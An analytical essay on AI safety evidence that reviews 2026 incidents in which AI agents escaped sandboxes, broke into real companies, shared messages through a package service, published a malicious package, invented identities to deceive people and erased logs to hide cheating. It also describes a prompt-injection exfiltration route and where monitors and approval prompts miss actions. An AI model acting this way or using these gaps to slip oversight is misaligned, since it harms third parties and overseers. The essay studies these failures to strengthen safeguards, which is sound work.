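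A signature makes behavioural tests more useful because it can tie them to a particular model. If the test report includes the model's fingerprint and the model in service has the same one, the tests were run on the same weights. If the fingerprints differ, perhaps because someone has fine-tuned or compressed the model, the tests did not cover the model in service, and the developer has to show that the old results still apply. Matching fingerprints do not show whether the instructions, tools and users are similar enough to those in the test.

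The same limit applies to the tools that an AI agent uses. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates two risks in any outside resource. It may contain malicious code, or it may feed the agent malicious instructions (prompt injection). Verifying signatures, pinning the version and reviewing the source code address the first risk but not the second. A tool that fetches documents can pass all these checks, work as designed and still deliver a document that an attacker wrote, because the signature covers only the tool's own code.

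Tools that run on someone else's server are even harder to check, because their operators can change them after a customer has approved them. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory. It advises customers to treat any others as untrusted and to try them first on fake data, in an environment where they can do little damage. Such a trial provides behavioural evidence only about the version the server was running at the time.

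## Incident reports from 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of AI agents that crossed a boundary meant to stop them, or did harm without crossing one. The structural claims in these accounts failed for different reasons. At OpenAI, the model got past the design. In tests that an outside company built for Anthropic, the design was never in place. In one of Anthropic's products, the design worked but did not cover the harm.

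### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI gives its models hacking exercises, including a set called ExploitGym, to measure how well they can attack computer systems. It turns off the filters that would stop a customer from using a model this way, so that it can see the most the model can do. The sandbox is then the main safeguard against harm. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" whose one permitted path was an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet for agents to install. OpenAI also intended most agents to work without contact with one another.

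OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox but does not say how. Monitors that read models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI was running the evaluations to measure how well the model could find flaws, so the sandbox had to work before anyone knew what it had to withstand.

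OpenAI's technical report describes an incident that began during training. On May 8, an agent received a task that required files from the internet. It had no internet access, so it tried to get out through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

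An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people in charge of incident response did not learn how significant it was. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The monitoring worked that day, but the response failed when the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

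On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the flaws they knew about. The evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's log, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. Another attempt succeeded about 35 hours later. Treating the three failures as an implementation check would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the repair had worked.

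Between July 10 and 13, agents looking for answers to their exercises broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

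On July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged odd credential use that came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Responders stopped the exercises and searched files the agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials there, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems.

The choice of tasks affected how hard the agents pushed against the sandbox boundary. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A sandbox trial that used only solvable tasks might have recorded little pressure on the boundary. The message board also undermined the evaluation, because agents shared discoveries between runs and the runs were therefore not independent trials.

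OpenAI's main lesson about structural claims is that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." (An invariant is a property that is meant to always hold.) Systems change quickly, and several changes that look harmless can together create a security gap. OpenAI therefore wants its own AI agents to attack its research environment continuously to check that the guarantees still hold.

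Repeated checks would have helped with at least one of the flaws. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents used that flaw on July 19, and a routine list of missing updates could have warned the staff. But the flaws that first let the agents out were previously unknown, so continuous testing will work only if the testers search about as well as the model does. The July agents had very large reasoning budgets and shared what they learned, so a single test agent working alone for an hour would be a poor substitute.

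### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic pays outside companies to build some of its hacking tests. In tests built by one of them, Irregular, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Claude did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup.

Neither company knew this, and it seems nobody had tested the connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists carefully checking all internet access paths as one of the steps that might have prevented the incidents. For most evaluations, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had finished.

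Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Three models attacked real organisations instead:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
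- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. They didn't have to break out of anything.

Anthropic found the incidents after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found these six within two days. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

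Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It came across a batch that its first search had missed, including a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, from training as well as tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, all in tests that Irregular had built.

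Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This ratio combines how often the connection was open with how often a model did harm through it, and Anthropic does not report the two separately, so it is not a failure rate for Claude or for the sandbox. The runs are also not independent trials of the setup, because they shared a supplier and a type of mistake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the test environment correctly. In these tests that safeguard was missing, so only the models' own training could keep them off the internet. A simple connection test from inside one of the affected machines would probably have exposed the mistake at once, whereas at OpenAI such a test could have passed despite an unknown flaw.

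### How the false statement changed the test

The sentence about internet access was also part of the information the models had. Designers of hacking tests often include realistic details, so a model that has been told it is offline has some reason to treat a real company's website as part of the test. Anthropic had meant to measure hacking skill in a simulation, but the transcripts recorded how models behaved on the real internet after their operator had told them they were offline.

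In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It said Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

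The change came partly from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model described it as real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the edited transcript explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although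 in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Reminders of the task's limits also helped, but the effect faded quickly. When a reminder was the last thing in Mythos 5's context, the model stopped in 90% of runs. It stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

The false statement probably contributed to the harm, since a clear correction changed the model's behaviour, but it does not fully explain it. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it saw each piece separately, and weaker hints changed its writing more than its actions. These experiments restarted the model partway through a long run, so its earlier misbehaviour may have influenced the results.

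Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise, because the test network could reach it and the names matched. If a test network is supposed to contain only permitted targets, being able to reach a target looks like permission to attack it. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue.

In July Anthropic had also taken some encouragement from the internal research model, which stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so its restraint may have been luck. The original run was a weak test of restraint because it was a single trial under a false premise. It was also not a clean measure of hacking skill, because the model had left the exercise its designers meant to score. Anthropic now tells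 evaluators to phrase network limits as instructions, not as facts about the environment.

### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic product for office work that runs on the user's computer. The version at issue ran Claude inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Claude could see only the folders the user had shared, and a filter allowed outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work.

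Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, and it did check the destination of each request, but not whose account the request would use. In January 2026, a firm called Prompt Armor showed how an attacker could exploit this (Willison, 2026). Hidden instructions in a malicious file in a shared folder led Claude to send other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list.

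Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", but later in the same article calls the filter "the piece that failed". Both descriptions are fair, because the filter enforced its rule correctly but the rule did not stop data from reaching an attacker. Similarly, the monitor on Flight 903 correctly enforced a rule that did not suit a stall. Testing whether the filter blocked unapproved addresses would not have found the problem.

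Anthropic now treats approving an address as giving the agent access to every function available there. The repaired filter accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the credentials of that Cowork session. A safety case that includes the claim "data can go only to approved addresses" therefore needs to list what someone could do with the data at each address.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

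AISI's case differs because nobody claimed that the model was offline. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test and, as is usual in such tests, ran it without the safeguards that block cyberattacks. AISI reported on August 4 that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Moody (2026) notes that agents in this test invented human identities and used them to deceive people.

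A better network check would not have prevented this, because the connection was working as intended. The test had to rely on the model's restraint, clear limits to the task, and people or programs watching the run. The incident also weakens the excuse that Claude attacks real systems only when an operator has told it that they are simulated. But the AISI test was a different exercise from the Irregular cases, so comparing them does not show how much the false statement mattered.

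### Training on private reasoning

A structural claim can also be about a procedure. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. This check is less useful if training has rewarded reasoning that looks good, because the model may then learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic therefore tries not to use this reasoning when calculating rewards.

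That procedure sometimes failed. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and traced this to several misconfigurations in its training software. It had an automated system for reviewing training environments (the tasks and settings in which a model practises), but by spring 2026 staff were producing environments faster than the system could check them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

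In April Anthropic stopped changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It has since added technical measures to make accidental training on the reasoning less likely.

A model may keep what it learned from a training mistake even after the mistake is fixed, whereas an open network connection does no further harm once it is closed. A training mistake could also weaken several safeguards at once, because monitors and investigators read the same reasoning. Anthropic's assessment of the hacking incidents relied mainly on Claude's reasoning. Its finding that Claude had not tried to conceal its actions is reassuring, but a record of those actions supports the finding better than the reasoning does.

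### Better isolation or better-behaved models

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they need stronger isolation and better-behaved models. The dispute is over how much to expect from isolation and how much from the models' behaviour.

The argument for isolation is that it limits what a model can do, whereas training affects only what the model tends to do. Anthropic made this case in May with an example from an internal exercise. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked routine but asked it to send out the employee's login credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from a legitimate user, so there was nothing unusual to trigger Claude's training or filters. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented this. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026)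 describes a similar choice at Microsoft, which moved control of one of its agents from the model to the software around it.

The isolation boundary has to be strong enough to contain the model. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Trail of Bits researcher who found that a cyber-capable OpenAI model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine often enough to remove "all doubt" that such machines are inadequate. In May, Anthropic had called the virtual machine software in its products dependable. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic was describing the software's record in use, while the researcher was testing whether a strong model could escape. The test is more relevant to a safety case about a strong model. The result is a reason to improve isolation, and it does not show that anyone can rely on the model's good behaviour.

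Green, a cryptographer, raises a more basic difficulty. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green observes that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but still left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed what other agents did. Personal assistants that passed instructions to each other through email and shared documents would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine to another. Green adds that nobody has yet seen self-replicating instructions of this kind outside research.

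A laboratory can remove a package service from its sandboxes, as OpenAI did, but an assistant that cannot read email is not much use to most people, so its boundary has to let through the kind of message that could cause the harm. This is the scope problem from Claude Cowork, but a stricter list of addresses can't solve it here.

Anthropic believes the Irregular incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But it also says that infrastructure will only ever be one layer, and that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." OpenAI draws a similar conclusion. It is adding separate layers of network control and training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

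So far, the measurements do not justify much reliance on good behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a safeguard. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, in this case correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic also says that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

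The two remedies also affect each other. OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion while agents had unintended access to the internet and the message board. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting the infrastructure around them, and that this behaviour had become more common. Weak isolation during training may therefore have helped teach the model to look for gaps in its isolation.

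Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In later simulations, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. A safety case therefore can't treat sandbox failure and model misbehaviour as independent. Littlewood and Rushby's argument has the same problem with a capable model.

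Isolation seems the better safeguard for hacking tests, because most of them do not need a connection to the outside world, and a laboratory can remove the connection and check that it is gone. Assistants that handle email have to rely more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. The evidence so far supports only modest claims about either, so it makes sense to limit what such an assistant can reach and do. Improving isolation may also take several attempts. Green reports that in late September, after two months of repairs, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a chatbot outside its environment.

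### Cases that nobody counted

Incident reports alone cannot show how often a safeguard fails. Estimating that rate also requires knowing how many incidents nobody found and how many runs under the same conditions ended without harm.

The first number could be large. Both organisations that Anthropic reached in July had missed the intrusions, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that researchers found OpenAI agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. Moody describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

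Even Anthropic's very large second search could have missed incidents. The first search missed the fourth incident because it never reached the transcripts that contained it. The second covered far more transcripts and found all four known incidents again. But a search that missed half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, so this is weak evidence of high recall. Anthropic had also already studied those four, so it probably knew better what to look for than it would with an unfamiliar incident. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the transcripts would be a better test.

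The incident reports also leave out the number of safe runs. Suppose an open connection led to seven harmful runs. If the connection was open in 70 runs, models did harm in 10% of them, but if it was open in 70,000, they did harm in 0.01%. The reports would look the same in both cases. They also leave out most of the times a sandbox worked, such as when an agent tried to get out and failed, so it is unsafe to conclude from a collection of incidents that sandboxes usually fail.

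Counting minor failures regularly would help to fill the gap, and would provide more information than waiting for another serious incident. In a review of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. These are the equivalent of the Nimrod's fuel leaks. The count would need to include the number of runs and the version of each model, since a change in either could change the total.

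Companies also differ in how hard they look for incidents. Anthropic reported its fourth incident because it had kept the transcripts and went back to them. Another company with the same problem might have nothing to report if it hadn't done the same. The Next Web points out that laws requiring companies to report serious incidents apply only once a company knows about an incident, and finding out can be expensive. A rule that penalised reported incidents without also requiring a search could therefore reward companies for not looking.

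Outside investigators can correct some of this. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate how its models had behaved, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters. The companies' own first accounts need particular caution. OpenAI's July 21 statement did not mention the warning signs from May and June, which appeared in its report five weeks later, and Anthropic changed its explanation of the Irregular incidents after about six weeks.

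## Measurements of monitors and approvals in use

Incident reports record failures but not how often the safeguards worked. Developers have started to publish rates for two common safeguards, approval by a person and review by a monitor. Most of the figures concern Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the results, but it describes its methods in enough detail for a reader to work out what "a human approves each action" and "a monitor watches the agent" mean in practice.

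### A human approves each action

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

An approval rate estimates how often users click "yes", not how often they let something dangerous through. Most requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. If 3% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests and catches every dangerous one. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the dangerous ones.

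To measure recall, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

These testers had no project to protect, so programmers at work might do better. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The exact level is uncertain, but the decline fits what Anthropic had already seen in ordinary use, where people pay less attention as requests pile up. Users do still review some things, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

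"Each action" also implies that no action skips approval, but about a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, and reviewers catch 13.6% of those they see, people stop about 10% of them (0.75 × 0.136). This estimate is rough because it combines data from real users and paid testers, and because some users may skip requests only where an agent can do little damage.

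Approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user had consented to anything. Measuring how carefully users read approval requests could not have revealed these flaws, because users saw no request before the code ran.

Checking that an approval step works mechanically is much easier. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a good implementation check, in which a confirmation step carried out every action the user confirmed and blocked every action the user declined. But in an earlier version, which the researchers used for two of their studies, the confirmation message showed only the tool's name, not what the agent would do with it. The paper states that the check does not establish informed consent.

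Anthropic first responded to careless approval by having Claude Code ask for permission less often. It added a sandbox that lets Claude Code write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. This figure, first published in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), comes from use by Anthropic's own staff. It estimates how many interruptions the sandbox saves, but does not show that harm fell by the same amount or that the sandbox would contain a model trying to get out.

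Fewer requests might still improve safety indirectly. If a session produces 16 requests instead of 100, users may stay closer to the 17% end of the range than the 5% end. But Anthropic does not report how carefully users read the remaining requests. Those requests also differ from the old ones, because a larger share are for permission to cross the sandbox boundary.

### An automatic checker

Anthropic's second response was auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. In its May article, Anthropic said that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

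Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and they may be harder for a checker to notice too. Anthropic also used this set to choose between versions of the checker, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is. However, overeager actions seem to be a difficult category, since the checker missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

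Auto mode's 83% recall partly reflects a choice about false alarms. Auto mode has two stages, and the second rechecks whatever the first flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions and raised misses to 17%. A recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate, because a checker that blocked everything would have perfect recall.

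In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. It did far better than the testers on the same commands, blocking 800 that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. The increase from the earlier 83% figure doesn't show that auto mode had improved, because the two tests used different kinds of action.

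The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those (5%), so requiring both approvals would have reduced the misses to 110. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the checker also caught (15%). They therefore did worse on the commands that the checker missed, much as Yang's language-model judges tended to miss the same actions. A careful expert would probably catch more than the testers did, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

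### Coverage and recall

All these recall figures count only actions that reached the checker. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions it checks but checks only 60% of the agent's activity. If harmful actions are spread evenly, it catches 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%, of them. It checks but fails to flag another 6%, and the remaining 40% never reach it. Raising recall to 100% would increase the share caught to 60%, while raising coverage to 100% would increase it to 90%. The developer should therefore work on coverage first, but the recall figure alone doesn't show this.

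Auto mode has a gap of this kind by design, because its checker does not review edits to files inside the project folder or actions that only read files. Anthropic exempts the edits to save time, and notes that programmers can review them later in the project's version history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, found that this gap mattered. It tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised.

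| Stage | Unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taken by the agent | 142 | 100% |
| Reached the checker | 91 | 64% of those taken (coverage) |
| Blocked | 27 | 30% of those that reached it (recall) |

Overall, the checker blocked 19% of unauthorised actions (0.64 × 0.30) and missed 81%. This is far worse than Anthropic's 17% miss rate, but the test deliberately used tasks with unclear permission, where Anthropic says its checker is weakest. Another AI model did most of the labelling, with some human verification. Neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use. The 51 unauthorised actions that never reached the checker are a more lasting concern, because a better checker would not have caught them.

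Monitoring can also leave out a whole category of work. In the METR study *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began testing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

A model's own actions may also reduce coverage. OpenAI reviewed its training and evaluation runs and found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide cheating from the grading software. None of the observed attempts affected the logs that OpenAI's monitors read. In October METR argued that companies should protect such logging tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

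A check that never raises an alarm is also a problem, because its log looks the same whether the agent behaved well or the check was switched off. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) distinguishes between checks in a working system that never raise an alarm, those that always do and those that do not run.

### OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident includes two encouraging figures about the safeguards in its products. The agents in the incident ran without those safeguards, so both figures describe what might have happened with the safeguards in place.

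The first comes from a test that OpenAI built afterwards to measure how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on hacking exercises. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that customers get. OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT settings in one passage, and in another it reports a similar drop with the settings for Codex, its coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary.

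OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs, and a ratio is hard to use without them. A 100-fold drop would leave 50 harmful runs in 10,000 if the starting rate was 50%, but only one if it was 1%. Confirming the drop also takes a large sample. If the starting rate was 10%, the rule of three would require about 3,000 runs, none of them harmful, to support a claim that the new rate is no higher than 0.1%. The word "can" also suggests that not every setting or model achieves the full reduction.

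Even if the ratio is accurate, it describes how the model tends to behave under particular instructions, which do not prevent it from doing anything. The instructions might also defeat the purpose of a hacking test, so OpenAI would need to show that the model still attempts the exercises fully with these settings before using them in its own evaluations.

The second figure concerns auto-review, a Codex feature in which another model reviews actions that need special permission before they run. OpenAI applied it to a set of recorded runs from the incident and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is useful evidence because an attack takes many steps, and blocking one may be enough to stop it. If a reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of five such actions.

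One reason for caution is that OpenAI does not report how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. A recording cannot show what the agents would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked them, and these agents were unusually persistent. Auto-review sometimes asks the user to confirm an action, but no user was present to answer in these evaluations. An alarm also does not stop a run by itself, as OpenAI had learned in June.

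The other difficulty is hindsight. OpenAI acknowledges that when it reviewed past runs, it improved its recall for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident "with the benefit of hindsight". It also says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI had already studied the attack, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform against an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI does not say whether it had also adjusted auto-review.

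A fairer test includes some attacks that the developers have not seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran such a test on Anthropic's auto mode. It shared one set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the checker, and kept another set secret for the retest. On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic never saw the secret set, the improvement there did not come simply from memorising Apollo's examples.

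OpenAI has since described a broader approach that combines tests on recorded incidents with simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. The audits should help most with the problem of hindsight, because nobody has yet studied the failures they might find.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model had an 83% chance of ranking a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. In May 2026 Anthropic mentioned a case in which a Claude model worked out unprompted which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

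Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real runs, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testing will then show harm in 0.20 × 2%, or 0.4%, of runs. In general, if p is the real rate and q is the share of tests the model recognises, the measured rate is (1 − q) × p. Running more tests makes the estimate of 0.4% more precise but does not bring it closer to 2%. If the model recognises every test, the developer will record no harm in any number of trials, and the rule of three will give a reassuring bound on the rate of harm in recognised tests, not in real runs.

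Tests can also overstate the danger. In the Irregular tests, Claude attacked real systems after its operator had told it that it was in a simulation. A model may behave better when it suspects that its honesty is being tested, but it may take less care when it believes its targets are fictional. A developer therefore can't just adjust test results upwards on the assumption that they understate the danger.

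In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios were meant to be tempting, so this rate is probably higher than in ordinary work. But *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) notes Anthropic's caution that newer models may be behaving more carefully because they suspect a test, which would make the rate too low. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

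Evidence from real use avoids most of this problem but has others. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs overall. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session for different reasons, or if people choose auto mode for safer tasks.

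### Unrepresentative tests and changing models

Even a model that never suspects it is being tested can perform differently in use, because the test does not resemble real use. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports on a filter whose developers had tuned its rules to particular patterns of harmful text. They tested it on 80,000 samples built from templates, but it caught a smaller share of harmful text written by a language model. The same experiment made another safeguard, a monitor that flags more than 60 requests a minute, look worse than it was. The monitor raised many false alarms because the test software was sending about 250 samples a second.

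A test can also be too easy to show what a safeguard contributes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times on each of three Claude models running in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on any model succeeded. Ten repetitions of one attack are not independent trials. Counting each attack once, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 4%, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

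These results provide almost no evidence about auto mode. Attacks on the same models without any added safeguards succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts, which would be about two in 2,160. A difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. The attacks had also been designed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have been weaker against the newer ones. On another company's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. A safety case should use the figure that matches the type of attacker it covers.

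Measurements also go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of the auto-review feature in the comparison, which Anthropic warned could change the results. Coverage in Claude Code was also falling, even for users whose software had stayed the same, because more users were setting up rules that let some commands run without an approval request. In June, about half of the active users of its command-line version had such rules, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

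### When a structural claim is better evidence

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a measured tendency with an enforced limit. In its experiments, coding agents worked under written rules, and some runs added a gate that refused certain destructive requests. Without the gate, agents under a neutral set of rules crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, none of those destructive requests got through, although it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent made seven such requests. The gate's log recorded seven refusals, and the log of the simulated service behind it recorded no requests.

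No agent crossed the boundary in 90 steps. On that evidence alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the crossing rate per step. The gate supports a stronger claim if every request to cross the boundary has to pass through it. The gate's rule doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, and the two logs are a good check on its implementation.

A structural claim is better evidence than a measurement when a simple mechanism can rule out the harm and someone can check that mechanism directly. It is especially valuable if the harm is too rare or too serious to count in trials, if the model may recognise tests, or if the developer replaces the model every few weeks. Anthropic gives the example of passwords and other credentials. If they never enter the sandbox, an agent inside cannot send them out, whether the cause would have been a careless user, an attacker or a method the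 model found itself. When auto mode appeared, Willison similarly said he trusted fixed limits on files and networks much more than a check that relies on AI.

A fixed limit cannot replace judgement when it cannot distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. For example, the same command to delete an old copy of some code may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake. The checker has to interpret what the user agreed to, so its recall still needs measuring.

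Auto mode now has a category called "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service, and Anthropic says the checker is designed never to approve them. This is not a fixed limit, because the checker must first recognise that an action belongs in the category. A safety case that relied on "never" would need a measurement of how often the checker recognises such actions. The earlier version missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to send out data, which suggests that the checker sometimes fails to do so.

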